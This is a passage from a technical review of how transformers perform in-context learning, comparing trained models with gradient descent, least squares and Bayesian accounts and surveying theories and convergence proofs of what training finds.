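- After a simple rescaling, the average of the two sets of attention weights worked as well as either set.
- Inputs larger than those in training raised both errors equally.
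- Applying each layer repeatedly, with a reduced step size, lowered both errors along the same curve.

The match between the trained layer and one gradient step is more convincing because one step is a poor method for this task. Ten noiseless examples determine all ten weights, so least squares would make no errors. With the inputs used here, spread evenly between −1 and 1, the best single gradient step still has about half the squared error of always guessing zero. The trained layer made the same mistakes as the gradient step, so they didn't agree simply because both were accurate.

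However, a layer this simple could hardly have learned anything else. If the query token holds (x, 0), example i can only add a product of this form to the prediction:

(a · xᵢ + byᵢ)(xᵢ · Ax + yᵢ c · x)

The first factor comes from the value matrix and the second from the query-key score. Reversing the sign of every label should reverse the prediction, and only the terms with a single yᵢ behave that way. The other terms just add error. Summed over the examples, the useful terms are

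Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ · Mx)

for some fixed matrix M. This is a gradient step from zero weights, with M in place of the learning rate. Since all ten coordinates have the same symmetric distribution, the best M treats them alike, and only one number is left to learn. A theorem in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) points the same way. As *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises it, the optimal transformer takes a single step of preconditioned gradient descent.

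Training did find gradient descent here, but the architecture offered no rival method.

### GD++ and deeper models

Models with more layers have more options, and they didn't settle on plain gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues found that their two-layer and five-layer models beat the same number of gradient steps. A variant they named GD++ described these models better. Besides taking a gradient step, each layer of GD++ changes the inputs:

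xⱼ ← xⱼ − γ Σᵢ xᵢ (xᵢ · xⱼ)

The layer shrinks the examples most along the directions in which they vary most. Suppose the sums of squares along two directions are 4 and 1. With γ = 0.1, the layer multiplies the two coordinates by 0.6 and 0.9, so the sums become 1.44 and 0.81. Gradient descent converges faster when these sums are more equal. With the best learning rate for each case, a step leaves 60% of the error in the weights with the original sums and 28% with the new ones.

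The trained models matched GD++ almost perfectly. This is weaker evidence than the one-layer result, because plain gradient descent had already failed to match and GD++ has extra numbers to tune. The five-layer version has ten, a learning rate and a γ for each layer. Still, ten is few compared with the 2,420 weights in five layers of four 11 × 11 matrices, and the match held over thousands of new functions. A more serious weakness is that averaging the trained and constructed weights no longer worked for the five-layer model, so the two may have produced their nearly identical outputs in different ways.

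The match was also less close when the models used softmax attention and layer normalization, as ordinary transformers do. In another experiment, von Oswald and colleagues put an MLP before a linear-attention layer and trained both on sine waves. They compared the result with a network whose output layer takes an exact gradient step. The predictions were similar, but the cosine similarity between their sensitivities to the input stayed below 1. Even a cosine of 1 would only show that the two curved functions had parallel slopes at the tested points. The experiment also can't provide evidence of gradient descent on hidden weights, because the prompt changes only the output weights in this set-up.

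With softmax attention, the same computation can fit two quite different descriptions. Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, trained one softmax layer to classify points on a sphere from labelled examples. They report that it takes a step of kernel gradient descent, which fits a linear model to features whose dot products measure how close two points are. In their construction, the score of each class is a constant times

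Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ

where αᵢ is the softmax weight on example i and yᵢ is a vector with a 1 for that example's class. To read this as a gradient step, they need a learning rate that depends on the query and gets smaller when many examples lie nearby. Ordinary gradient descent fixes its weights before it sees the query. The formula is also a vote among the examples in which closer ones count more, so no comparison of outputs could decide between the two descriptions.

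### What matching predictions can exclude

Akyürek and colleagues compared full transformers, which have softmax and feed-forward layers, to textbook methods. The predictions of a 16-layer model trained on noiseless linear functions of eight inputs closely matched those of least squares, and were much less similar to those of nearest-neighbour methods or one gradient step. With fewer than eight examples, many weight vectors fit the data. Least squares conventionally uses the shortest one, and the transformer's predictions matched that choice too.

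Their results rule out nearest neighbours and a single gradient step for this model, but not gradient descent with many steps. Gradient descent on a linear model, started from zero weights, also converges to the shortest weight vector that fits the data, so a long enough run makes the same predictions as the exact solution.

A transformer's depth can affect which algorithm describes it best. Of the methods Akyürek and colleagues tried, one gradient step came closest to matching a one-layer transformer, though the fit was poor. Ridge regression came closest for models with two to four layers, and least squares for those with eight or more.

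Transformers are also less precise than the algorithms they resemble. Liu, Grogan and colleagues found in *Can Transformers Solve Least Squares to High Precision?* that the transformers' mean squared error stopped improving at about 10⁻⁵, nine orders of magnitude worse than gradient descent's. The transformers had trouble even learning to multiply pairs of numbers precisely. If they run gradient descent, they do so approximately, as the constructions with multiplication gadgets do.

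On the forum LessWrong, the user abhayesian argued that behavioural evidence is already enough to conclude that the transformer in Garg and colleagues' experiment learned something close to a general-purpose learning algorithm. The transformer matched two-layer networks trained for 5,000 steps. According to abhayesian, averaging the nearest examples can't explain this match, and the inputs have too many dimensions for memorised weights to work well. The transformer also copes with some changes in the inputs.

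This argument successfully excludes two poor methods, but many good ones remain. The match is also between average errors. If two predictors each have a squared error of 0.17 and their mistakes are unrelated, the average squared difference between them is 0.34. A transformer could therefore equal the trained network's score while often disagreeing with it. As for robustness, Garg and colleagues mostly changed the relation between the examples and the query within a prompt, which is a milder test than prompts unlike any in training. (abhayesian doubts that the result extends to large language models, and has cited the differences between them and the shallow models of von Oswald and colleagues.)

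### Looking for the weights with probes

If a transformer stores regression weights, a probe should be able to recover them from its residual stream. Akyürek and colleagues trained probes on each layer of a transformer that had learned four-input regression. The probes recovered Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ well by about layer 7 and the least-squares weight vector by about layer 12. The sum is proportional to the first gradient step from zero.

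Small MLP probes worked better than linear ones, so the model stores both quantities in a nonlinear form, unlike the constructions. Because a nonlinear probe might do part of the calculation itself, Akyürek and colleagues also probed a transformer that did not need to learn from its examples, since it was trained with one fixed weight vector. The probes recovered the sum much less accurately from that transformer, so they weren't simply computing it from the raw examples.

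The order of the two quantities is consistent with gradient descent, but also with the direct formula for ridge regression, which starts from Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ too. A failed probe would have been evidence against the model storing regression weights in an accessible form, but not against the linear-attention construction, which changes the targets and never stores weights.

abhayesian takes the improvement from layer to layer as a sign that the transformer refines its weights step by step. But Akyürek and colleagues trained a new probe for each layer, and almost any network makes its answer easier to read in later layers. A stronger test would use the same probe throughout. If one fixed probe found a rough weight vector in an early layer and better ones later on, the model would have to be updating a quantity that it always stores in the same format.

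*Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) compares algorithms by how quickly they improve. It treats each layer as one step of an algorithm and retrains the final readout for every layer. Plain gradient descent might halve the error at each step, giving 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625, while a second-order method such as Newton's can square it, giving 0.5, 0.25, 0.0625 and 0.0039. The paper concludes that transformers reach the second-order rate. Plain gradient descent with one step per layer can't improve this quickly, although several steps per layer might for a while.

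### Switching off parts of the model

Changing a model's weights can show whether it depends on a particular part. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) changes the weights of a linear-attention model with one input and 50 examples. Varying the query while keeping the examples fixed traced out the model's fitted line, which closely matched the least-squares line. The line hardly changed when all but one of the output weights were set to zero.

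This rules out any account in which the answer depends on many output weights working together. The paper's own construction, which uses the closed-form solution instead of gradient steps, also carries the answer in the surviving weight. But the two methods are hard to tell apart on this task. For 50 standard normal inputs, one gradient step of the right size typically gives a slope within about 20% of the least-squares slope. Distinguishing them would require prompts whose inputs are unusually spread out or bunched together.

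The follow-up *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026) studies a masked model, in which each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In this model, one output weight gives a line with the right slope at slightly the wrong height, and 50 others correct the height. This division of the calculation can't be seen from the model's predictions alone.

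### Prompts unlike the training data

Least squares works equally well whichever directions the inputs lie in. Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, tested whether trained transformers share this property. They trained a transformer on 20-dimensional inputs drawn only from a random 10-dimensional subspace. It did well on new prompts from that subspace but failed on prompts from the ten perpendicular directions. When they mixed the two, the error rose gradually with the share of unfamiliar directions.

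Hill and colleagues conclude that neither least squares nor gradient descent can explain how these transformers generalise. Their results rule out a regression algorithm that works for arbitrary inputs, but the transformer could still run least squares or gradient descent on the directions found in its training inputs. During training, the input weights change only in proportion to the inputs they receive, so in directions perpendicular to all the training inputs they keep their random starting values (apart from any weight decay). Inputs in those perpendicular directions then reach later layers as noise, and gradient descent there would fail, as would any other algorithm.

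They got similar results when they restricted the functions' weights instead of the inputs. The transformer had then seen every input direction, but if every function in training has its weights in one subspace, the best predictor estimates weights only within that subspace. Even an ideally trained model would therefore fail on functions whose weights lie outside it. Ordinary least squares would succeed because it doesn't assume that the weights lie in the subspace.

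Even on familiar prompts, least squares was several orders of magnitude more accurate than the transformer once there were enough examples. The transformer was therefore not computing exact least squares, but it could still have been running gradient descent, which would also leave some error after a limited number of steps.

Hill and colleagues also found that the token vectors in the last layer varied mainly along two directions, which were nearly the same for every familiar prompt. In a test based on these directions, 94% of familiar prompts passed, compared with 19% of prompts from the perpendicular subspace. For a transformer trained on all 20 dimensions, over 90% of both kinds passed, so whether a prompt shows this pattern depends on the training data.

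Other kinds of shift show the same dependence, including the changes of scale and range described earlier. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* (2025) finds that changes in the inputs can hurt in-context regression more than changes in the function. Failure on shifted inputs is evidence that a model isn't running a given algorithm only if the algorithm itself would have succeeded on them. That was not the case for the one-layer model of von Oswald and colleagues, which got worse on larger inputs. The gradient step also got worse, because its learning rate no longer suited those inputs.

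### Recalling tasks and learning new ones

A transformer might also predict well by recognising functions from its training. Garg and colleagues tested this by training one on only 10,000 different linear functions. It predicted new functions about as well as their original model, which had an error of 0.0006 with 40 examples in its prompt. Choosing the best of the 10,000 functions would have given an error of about 0.5.

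Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) varied the number of training functions in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Each function had eight inputs, the labels were noisy, and they trained all the models on the same number of prompts. They calculated two reference predictions for every transformer.

The first assumes that the prompt uses one of the training functions. It averages those functions' weight vectors, giving more influence to those that fit the examples better, using the same weighting as the best predictor for an unknown MLP above. The second is ridge regression, which is optimal if the weights are drawn from a normal distribution.

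Suppose the training functions were y = −x and y = 2x, and the prompt gives one example, (1, 1), of a new function, y = x, with a noise variance of 0.25. The first method puts nearly all its weight on y = 2x and estimates a slope of 1.99, while ridge regression estimates 0.8. With ten such examples, the first method moves even closer to 2 and ridge regression reaches 0.98, so only ridge regression can learn the new function.

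With up to about 64 training functions, the transformers behaved like the first method and did badly on new functions. With more functions, they behaved more like ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues found a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ functions, or about 16,000 to 33,000. Training on more prompts from the same functions made the model rely more on recall below this threshold, but above it brought the model closer to ridge regression, even on functions it had never seen.

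The threshold varied between models. For a smaller transformer, it was between 2¹¹ and 2¹² functions. Weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, lowered the threshold. Increasing the number of inputs from eight to 32 raised it to about 2¹⁶, a modest increase given that the number of functions needed to cover all possibilities grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

A correct prediction for a function the model saw in training doesn't show that the model learned that function from the prompt. Testing the model on new functions can rule out pure recall, but it doesn't show which learning algorithm the model uses.

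### The Bayesian account

Xie and colleagues proposed in 2021 that in-context learning is a form of Bayesian inference. In this view, the model learns during pretraining which tasks are possible and how common each one is. It then averages the tasks' predictions, giving more weight to tasks that the examples make more likely. As with random MLPs, this average has the lowest possible squared error on the training distribution, so a perfectly trained model would have to produce it. Akyürek and colleagues found this pattern in noisy regression. When the noise had a quarter of the variance of the true weights, the Bayesian answer was ridge regression with a penalty of ¼, and the transformer's predictions were about 45 times closer to it than to least squares.

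*Context Collapse* presents Bayesian inference and gradient descent as two main explanations of in-context learning. They are compatible, because the Bayesian account describes which predictions the model makes and gradient descent is one way to compute them. For example, when the weights are normally distributed, gradient descent on a loss with the right penalty converges to the Bayesian answer.

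The experiments by Raventós and colleagues challenge one version of the Bayesian account. Above the threshold, the model didn't limit its predictions to the training functions, although doing so would have reduced its training loss. It predicted as if any normally distributed weights were possible. Imperfect memory of the training functions doesn't fully explain this. Raventós and colleagues compared the transformer with a Bayesian predictor that replaced each training function with a cloud of similar ones. Even when they chose the best width for the clouds, the transformer did better on new functions. Its predictions were Bayesian for a broader distribution than the one it had trained on, and the Bayesian account alone doesn't explain why training would produce that distribution.

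### From regression to language

The examples in a regression prompt contain everything needed to find the function, but those in a language prompt often don't. After "maison → house, chat → cat", gradient descent on the two word pairs could not reveal that "chien" means "dog". The model must already know the word, and the examples mainly show that the task is translation. This kind of recognition fits the Bayesian account more naturally than it fits the idea of an emulated network trained from scratch.

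The models also differ in their training, since von Oswald and colleagues trained theirs specifically to do regression from examples, while language models acquire in-context learning as a by-product of predicting text. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, therefore tested LLaMA-7B, a model trained on natural text. In-context learning and gradient descent responded differently to the order of the examples and changed the model's output probabilities in different ways. Shen and colleagues call the equivalence of the two "an open hypothesis". Their results are evidence against a close match between prompting and ordinary training, but a language model could still use gradient descent on some smaller internal problem.

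Von Oswald and colleagues expected their findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning. They still describe their trained transformers as mesa-optimizers, a term that Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2019 for trained models that are themselves optimisers. Whether the term fits depends on what counts as an optimiser. The one-layer model carries out a step of an optimisation algorithm, but it contains no separate representation of the loss that someone could replace with another.

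For example, a gradient step on absolute error from zero weights would use only the sign of each label:

Σᵢ sign(yᵢ)(xᵢ · x)

A linear-attention layer can't compute this with any weights. The model implements only the gradient update for squared error and has no general ability to optimize a given objective. It would be more reasonable to call a transformer an optimizer if it took its loss function from the prompt, though it is hard to say how many losses it would have to handle.

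### The effect of context as a change of weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues prove in *Learning without training* (2025) that adding context to a prompt has exactly the same effect on a transformer block's output as changing the weights of its feed-forward layer. This link between context and learning doesn't depend on regression.

The simplest case is a block without residual connections. Let a be the vector that attention passes to the feed-forward layer for the query alone, and a′ the vector it passes when the context is present. The feed-forward layer starts by computing Wa + b or Wa′ + b. We want a change ΔW that makes the first equal to the second:

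(W + ΔW)a = Wa′

One solution, as long as a isn't zero, is

ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / |a|²

Since aᵀa = |a|², multiplying ΔW by a gives W(a′ − a), which is the missing part. ΔW has rank one because it is a column vector times a row vector. Dherin and colleagues show that, of all the changes to W that supply the missing part, ΔW has the smallest sum of squared entries.

The XOR network from the earlier sections can serve as the feed-forward layer. Both rows of W are (1, 1), the biases are 0 and −1, and the output is h₁ − 2h₂. Suppose the query alone gives a = (1, 0), and the context changes this to a′ = (1, 1), so the output goes from 1 to 0. Then W(a′ − a) = (1, 1), and both rows of ΔW are (1, 0). Adding ΔW to W makes both rows (2, 1). The input (1, 0) now gives hidden values of 2 and 1, and the output is 2 − 2 = 0, the same as with the context.

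But the new weights reproduce the context's effect only for this query. Suppose the context also adds (0, 1) to a second query, (0, 1), to give (0, 2). The original network then outputs 0, but the changed network outputs 1 when given (0, 1) without context. A learner normally finds one set of weights and uses it for every query, whereas ΔW is different for each. The effect could also be written as a change to the bias instead of W, since adding W(a′ − a) to the bias gives the same output.

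Dherin and colleagues point out that the identity also holds for any weights, including the random ones a model has before training. An untrained transformer that ignores the pattern in its examples satisfies it as well as a good in-context learner does. So the identity alone can't explain why one model learns in context and another doesn't.

Any sequence of weight changes can be written as gradient descent if the loss may be different at every step. Moving a weight from 5 to 8 is a gradient step on the loss −3w with a learning rate of 1, and moving it from 8 to 1 is a step on 7w. This applies to Dherin and colleagues' result that successive tokens change the weights by gradient descent. They acknowledge that the gradient form follows algebraically from adding up the changes. In their view, the result is informative because of the particular changes, which measure how much each new token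 alters the attention output. For linear attention with suitable weights, these changes add up to a real gradient step on squared error, but those weights have to be learned in training or set by hand.

Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extend the identity to every token and every block, with standard residual connections and layer normalization. If f and g are the complete inputs to the feed-forward layer without and with context, the weight change is

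ΔW = W(g − f)fᵀ / |f|²

The feed-forward layer's output bias has to change too, because the residual connection carries some of the context's effect around that layer. In later blocks, the query's vector already contains information that earlier blocks took from the context, so removing the context from one of these blocks doesn't remove it from the whole computation. Dherin and colleagues handle this by changing the weights and biases of all the blocks together.

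Both papers check their formulas numerically, on transformers with five and ten layers, and find almost perfect agreement. Because the formulas are exact, this mainly confirms that the algebra and code are right. Other experiments in *Learning without training* tested results that the identity doesn't guarantee. In a transformer trained on linear regression, the weight changes equivalent to the context pointed in much the same direction as those from fine-tuning on the same examples, and both reduced the error in similar ways. When a recurrent network replaced attention, the identity still held, but the changes didn't settle down as the context grew. This supports the view that the particular changes a trained model produces are what matter, not the fact that they can be written as weight updates.

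Dherin and colleagues also looked for a single weight change that would replace the context for every query. They fitted it to as many as 100 queries in a one-layer transformer and tested it on 100 others. As they fitted it to more queries, the error on new queries fell and approached the error on the fitted ones. A fixed change that works for new queries is much closer to learning in the usual sense, and the identity doesn't guarantee that one exists.

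## Does training find the solutions that theory shows to exist?

A construction proves that suitable weights exist, and the regression experiments show that training sometimes finds weights close to them. Altabaa and colleagues checked how often theory and training agree across a much wider range of problems. They derived predictions for 19 tasks from seven theories of transformer ability, then trained transformers on those tasks.

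### Seven theories and 19 tasks

The tasks include checking whether any bit in a string is 1, taking a majority vote, looking up an item by its position, adding binary numbers, matching brackets and finding paths in a graph. Most of the theories replace the transformer with a simpler model of computation. Under these theories, a task is easy if that model can solve it at every input length and hard otherwise. The exception is sensitivity, which concerns learning rather than expressivity and applies to only nine of the tasks.

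Altabaa and colleagues ran three tests:

- They trained transformers with four layers, four heads and 256 coordinates per token, and tested them on new inputs of the same length. The lengths ranged from 8 to 256 and the training sets from 256 to 65,536 examples. With five training-set sizes and five random seeds, each task had 25 runs per length, all of 2,048 training steps.
- They trained on lengths of 8 to 32 and tested on lengths up to 256, using three model sizes and nine kinds of position code.
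- They gave the tasks to five pretrained language models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, with three solved examples in the prompt and lengths up to 128. They switched off step-by-step reasoning, because the theories describe a single forward pass.

For most tasks, a score of 0% means doing no better than the best constant answer. A task counted as easy in practice if at least one model scored 90% at the greatest length. In the second test, the same model also had to reach 90% at every shorter length. The table shows how many predictions were right.

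| Theory | Simplified model | Same length (19 tasks) | Longer inputs (16) | Pretrained models (17) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | Each head reads exactly one earlier position | 15 | 10 | 11 |
| AC⁰ | Circuits of fixed depth with AND, OR and NOT gates | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| TC⁰ | The same circuits with threshold gates added | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| C-RASP | Programs that count earlier positions with some property | 16 | 13 | 12 |
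| MPC | Machines that exchange short messages for a few rounds | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| BAPO | A limited flow of information from earlier to later tokens | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| Sensitivity | How often changing one bit changes the answer | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| Calling every task hard | – | 11 | 10 | 15 |

C-RASP clearly beats the baseline in the last row in both tests of small transformers, but TC⁰ and MPC never do. No theory beats it on the pretrained models, because those models solved only two of the 17 tasks at length 128. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks.

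### Predictions of "hard" and predictions of "easy"

In the same-length test, the theories made 40 predictions that a task was hard, and 34 (85%) were right. Of their 83 predictions that a task was easy, only 47 (57%) were right. Part of the gap arises because 11 of the 19 tasks were hard, so a random prediction of "hard" would be right 58% of the time. But predictions of "hard" still beat chance by more than predictions of "easy" did. The theories also overlap, so the 123 predictions aren't independent.

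Altabaa and colleagues attribute the difference to how theorists arrive at the two labels. Many predictions of "easy" rest on a handmade construction, which training may not find. Others mean only that theory doesn't rule the task out, as when a task is in TC⁰, even though transformers probably can't solve every problem in that class.

The six wrong predictions of "hard" come from models that leave out something real attention can do. Star-free, AC⁰ and BAPO assume hard attention, which can't average over the whole input, so they predict that majority is hard. Majority is simple with ordinary attention, because a token can attend equally to all the bits and compare the average with ½. Small transformers trained on at most 32 bits learned this task and could still do it with 256. C-RASP allows averaging but not lookup by content, so it wrongly predicts that two retrieval tasks are hard. Star-free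 also wrongly predicts that one of these is hard.

Training sometimes finds a known construction only by luck. A short C-RASP program checks whether brackets of a single type match by counting them. When Altabaa and colleagues trained transformers on short bracket strings, only one of 135 models still worked at length 256.

### Parity

A transformer can compute parity (whether the number of 1s in a string is odd) with one attention head and one feed-forward layer. If the last token attends equally to all n bits, it receives the fraction of 1s, and multiplying by n gives their number s. The feed-forward layer then computes

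r(s) − 2r(s − 1) + 2r(s − 2) − 2r(s − 3) + …

which zigzags between 0 and 1 as s increases. For s = 3, it gives 3 − 4 + 2 = 1. This takes n hidden units, and the trained models had 1,024 in each feed-forward layer.

Training found neither this solution nor any other that worked at length 256. Even with strings of eight bits and 65,536 training examples, the models got only 50% to 59% of their own training examples right, while guessing gets about 50%. Only 256 different strings of eight bits exist, so each one appeared about 256 times in the training set. The zigzag needs just eight hidden units for strings this short. Neither the size of the model nor a lack of data can explain the failure, so Altabaa and colleagues attribute it to optimisation. (More than 2,048 steps might have helped.)

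Theories based on star-free languages, AC⁰ and C-RASP correctly predict that parity is hard for transformers, but they predict this because their simplified models can't express parity, and the transformers failed for a different reason.

Parity is difficult to learn even when only two bits matter. In one task, the answer was the XOR of the bits at two fixed positions, which the model had to discover from examples. For strings of 64 bits or more, at most one of the 25 runs succeeded at each length. The task still counted as easy because the criterion was lenient.

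### Two-step induction

In the sequence b d a b c a, the last symbol is a. The previous a is in position 3, and the symbol after it is b, in position 4. Finding this b is one step of induction. A second step does the same from position 4: the previous b is in position 1, and the symbol after it is d, which is the answer to the two-step task.

Three attention layers are enough for two steps:

1. Every token copies the symbol before it.
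2. Every token looks for the latest token whose copied symbol matches its own, and stores that token's position and symbol. In the example, the last a stores position 4, and the b in position 4 stores the d.
3. The last token attends to the position it has stored, and copies the d from there.

Altabaa and colleagues cite a general construction by Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky that needs ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers for k steps, or three layers for k = 3. The trained models had four layers. They learned one step at every sequence length and two steps only for sequences of eight symbols, but they never learned three steps.

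Changing the training signal can affect whether training finds a solution. In another task, the transformer had to say whether a list of a graph's edges contained a particular edge. The small transformers failed when trained only on the final answer, but succeeded at every length except 128 when also trained to identify whether each edge in the list was the one in question. This second version also put the question before the list, so the extra training signal may not explain all of the improvement. Still, the result shows that a transformer of this size can represent a solution and that gradient descent can find it.

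### Why some expressible functions are hard to learn

Hahn and Rofin proposed an explanation for parity in 2024, which Altabaa and colleagues include as their seventh theory. It uses a function's average sensitivity, which is the number of bits that would change the answer if flipped one at a time, averaged over all inputs. For the majority of three bits, no single flip changes the answer for 000 or 111, and each of the other six strings has two bits that would change it, so the average is 12/8 = 1.5. For the parity of three bits, flipping any bit changes the answer, so the average is 3.

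The difference in average sensitivity grows with input length. At 256 bits, parity has an average sensitivity of 256, majority about 12.8, and the XOR of two fixed bits just 2. Hahn and Rofin show that if a function is very sensitive to its input, a transformer that computes it must be very sensitive to its own weights. Good weights then lie at isolated, sharp minima of the loss, so the theory predicts that a function is hard to learn if its average sensitivity grows in proportion to input length.

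The zigzag construction illustrates the problem. If the weight that produces the count is half a percent too large, a count of 200 becomes 201 and the parity comes out wrong. For 256 random bits, the count is almost always above 100, so the error is more than half a step of the zigzag and nearly every answer is wrong. The same error changes no answers for majority, because even 127, the largest count below the threshold of 128, rises only to 127.6.

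This can't fully explain the failure at eight bits, where half a percent hardly changes the count. Parity is also hard to learn because any seven of the eight bits contain no information about the answer, so a model that has learned to use seven has no lower error than one that ignores them all. In a majority vote, each bit helps a little on its own. Two-step induction may have a similar problem to parity, because finding the right position after one step doesn't give the answer.

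The sensitivity theory is also narrow. It applies only to functions of bits, with all inputs equally likely, so it doesn't directly apply to MLPs with real-valued inputs, such as those in the in-context learning experiments. In the same-length test, it predicted that only parity would be hard, and three of its eight predictions of "easy" were wrong, including the one for binary addition.

### A proof for linear regression

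For some simple cases, researchers have proved that training reaches a known in-context algorithm. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, 2023) studies one layer of linear attention that learns to predict y for a query from N noiseless examples of a random linear function. The analysis uses gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and averages the loss over infinitely many prompts.

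Convergence isn't obvious even here, because the loss isn't convex. The prediction depends on the product of a value weight v and a query-key matrix M. With a single input, M is just a number m. If the best product is 1, the loss is a constant plus a multiple of (vm − 1)². Starting from v = m = 0.1, both numbers grow until they reach 1. Starting from v = 0.1 and m = −0.1, both shrink towards zero, where the gradient vanishes and the model always predicts zero. Zhang and colleagues avoid such cases by starting v at a small positive number and M at a matching matrix of the form ΘΘᵀ, the matrix counterpart of a nonnegative number. All the other weights start at zero.

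From this start, they prove that training reaches the lowest possible loss. If all d input coordinates are independent with variance 1, the trained layer takes one gradient step from zero weights with a learning rate of

1 / (1 + (d + 1)/N)

This is the construction by von Oswald and colleagues, with the learning rate that suits the training prompts, which is 0.48 for d = N = 10. If the coordinates vary by different amounts, training finds a matrix that corrects for the differences.

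The model is limited because its learning rate stays fixed after training. Suppose d = 10 and the training prompts have 40 examples. Even with unlimited examples at test time, the model predicts only 78% of the correct value, so its squared error is 4.7% of what it would be if it always guessed zero. The error is worse if the test inputs are twice as large as those in training, because the layer then overestimates the function's weights by a factor of about four. Zhang and colleagues prove that training on prompts with varied input distributions also converges, but the layer still fails when the inputs change. In their experiments, larger transformers with softmax handled such changes better.

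### Learning to take several steps

*Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* proves a similar result for softmax attention. When one layer is trained to imitate a single step of gradient descent on an exponential loss, it converges to a step of normalized gradient descent instead. The paper then applies the trained layer repeatedly.

The paper presents this as evidence that transformers can discover algorithms other than the one they are taught. There is a simpler explanation. Let zᵢ be the input xᵢ multiplied by its label, 1 or −1, and let θ be the current weights. The loss is the average of exp(−θ · zᵢ), so

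−∇L/L = Σᵢ exp(−θ · zᵢ) zᵢ / Σᵢ exp(−θ · zᵢ)

The right-hand side is exactly what softmax attention computes with scores −θ · zᵢ and values zᵢ. Softmax always divides by the sum of the exponentials, so the layer can't produce the ordinary gradient. Its closest approximation is the normalized gradient multiplied by a typical value of the loss. The theorem confirms this by showing that, for inputs with variance σ² in each coordinate, the learned step size is close to the teacher's learning rate times exp(σ²/2), where exp(σ²/2) is about the average loss.

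A transformer can also take several steps by writing down intermediate results. Cai and Cao (2026), in *Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training*, study a linear-attention layer that reads the examples, outputs a weight vector for a linear function, adds it to the context and continues from there. They credit Huang and colleagues (2025) with showing that such a model can learn multi-step gradient descent from a teacher that supplies every step. Cai and Cao begin in the same way, then replace the teacher's steps with the true weights. The model now learns the Heavy-Ball method, which adds momentum to each step:

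wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − α∇L(wₜ) + β(wₜ − wₜ₋₁)

The coefficients α and β can differ from step to step. The model can compute the last term because the earlier weight vectors are still in the context. Momentum helps when the loss curves more in some directions than in others. When there are many input dimensions and ten Gaussian examples per dimension, each step of gradient descent with the best fixed learning rate leaves up to about 57% of the error, while each step of Heavy-Ball eventually leaves about 32%.

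This is a better example of training finding an algorithm that nobody demonstrated, since the same layer could also carry out plain gradient descent. But the proof covers very few steps. Ignoring constant factors, the number of steps grows like the fourth root of log d, which is only 1.9 for a million dimensions. The theorem also requires on the order of 10¹² dimensions to show that the model matches Heavy-Ball to within 10% of Heavy-Ball's remaining error. Cai and Cao point out that a much looser match is enough to show that the model converges faster than its teacher.

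Layer normalization is central to Wu, Zhang and Cao (2026), *Looped Transformers with Layer Normalization Provably Learn the Power Method*. The task is to find the direction in which a set of vectors varies most. The power method starts with a random vector, repeatedly multiplies it by XXᵀ, where the columns of X are the data, and rescales it each time. If XXᵀ stretches one direction by 4 and another by 1, then, ignoring the rescaling, the vector (1, 1) becomes (4, 1) and then (16, 1), turning towards the first direction.

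Wu and colleagues train a looped linear-attention layer only on its final answer. They prove that it converges to the power method, and they describe this as gradient descent favoring one algorithm among many. However, the starting weights and the symmetry of the data allow few alternatives. Throughout training, each layer computes a + cXXᵀa and rescales the result, and only the number c can change. As c grows, the first term becomes negligible and the layer performs a step of the power method. Similarly, the logistic regression proof leaves only two numbers to learn.

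### Nonlinear functions

In *Provable In-Context Learning of Nonlinear Regression with Transformers*, Li, Duan and Liang (2025) prove that training converges for a broad class of functions, which they say includes small neural networks. The main requirement is a limit on how steep the functions can be. Their model is a single softmax layer that predicts a weighted average of the labels in the prompt.

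The inputs make the problem much easier than it sounds. Every input, including the query, is one of K fixed vectors, and the prompt is long enough to contain all of them many times. Suppose K = 3 and the function's values at the three vectors are 1, 5 and 3. Before training, the layer attends equally to all examples and predicts about 3 for every query. Training increases the attention to examples whose input matches the query, so the prediction for the second vector moves from about 3 to 5.

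Li and colleagues show that this attention rises quickly at first and then slowly approaches 100%. Steeper functions produce larger gradients, so training needs smaller steps. The proof also requires the number of examples to grow as K³, which is about a million for K = 100, ignoring constant factors.

The trained layer works for an unknown MLP because the prompt already contains the right answer. It looks up the label and never has to work out the function's value at a new input. (Li and colleagues report that training behaves similarly in experiments with continuous inputs, but the theorem doesn't cover these.)

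### What the proofs assume

The table lists the main simplifications in each proof.

| Proof | Attention | Starting weights | Data | Training target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | One linear layer | Small and balanced, mostly zero | Gaussian inputs, noiseless linear labels | The query's label |
| *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression* | One softmax layer, looped after training | All zero | Gaussian inputs, two classes that a plane separates, at least on the order of d² examples | One gradient step |
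| Cai and Cao | One linear layer that reads its own outputs | Nearly all zero, with one block frozen | Gaussian inputs, at least ten examples per dimension | A teacher's gradient steps, then the true weights |
| Wu and colleagues | One linear layer with layer normalization, looped | One block set to the identity, the rest zero | Vectors of length 1, with no preferred direction | The direction of greatest variation |
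| Li and colleagues | One softmax layer | Query-key matrix zero, all other weights fixed | Inputs from K separated vectors | The query's label |

None of the models has a feed-forward layer or several layers with different weights. All five proofs also average the loss over the whole distribution of prompts, so they don't show how many training prompts a transformer needs.

### Multilayer perceptrons with unknown hidden weights

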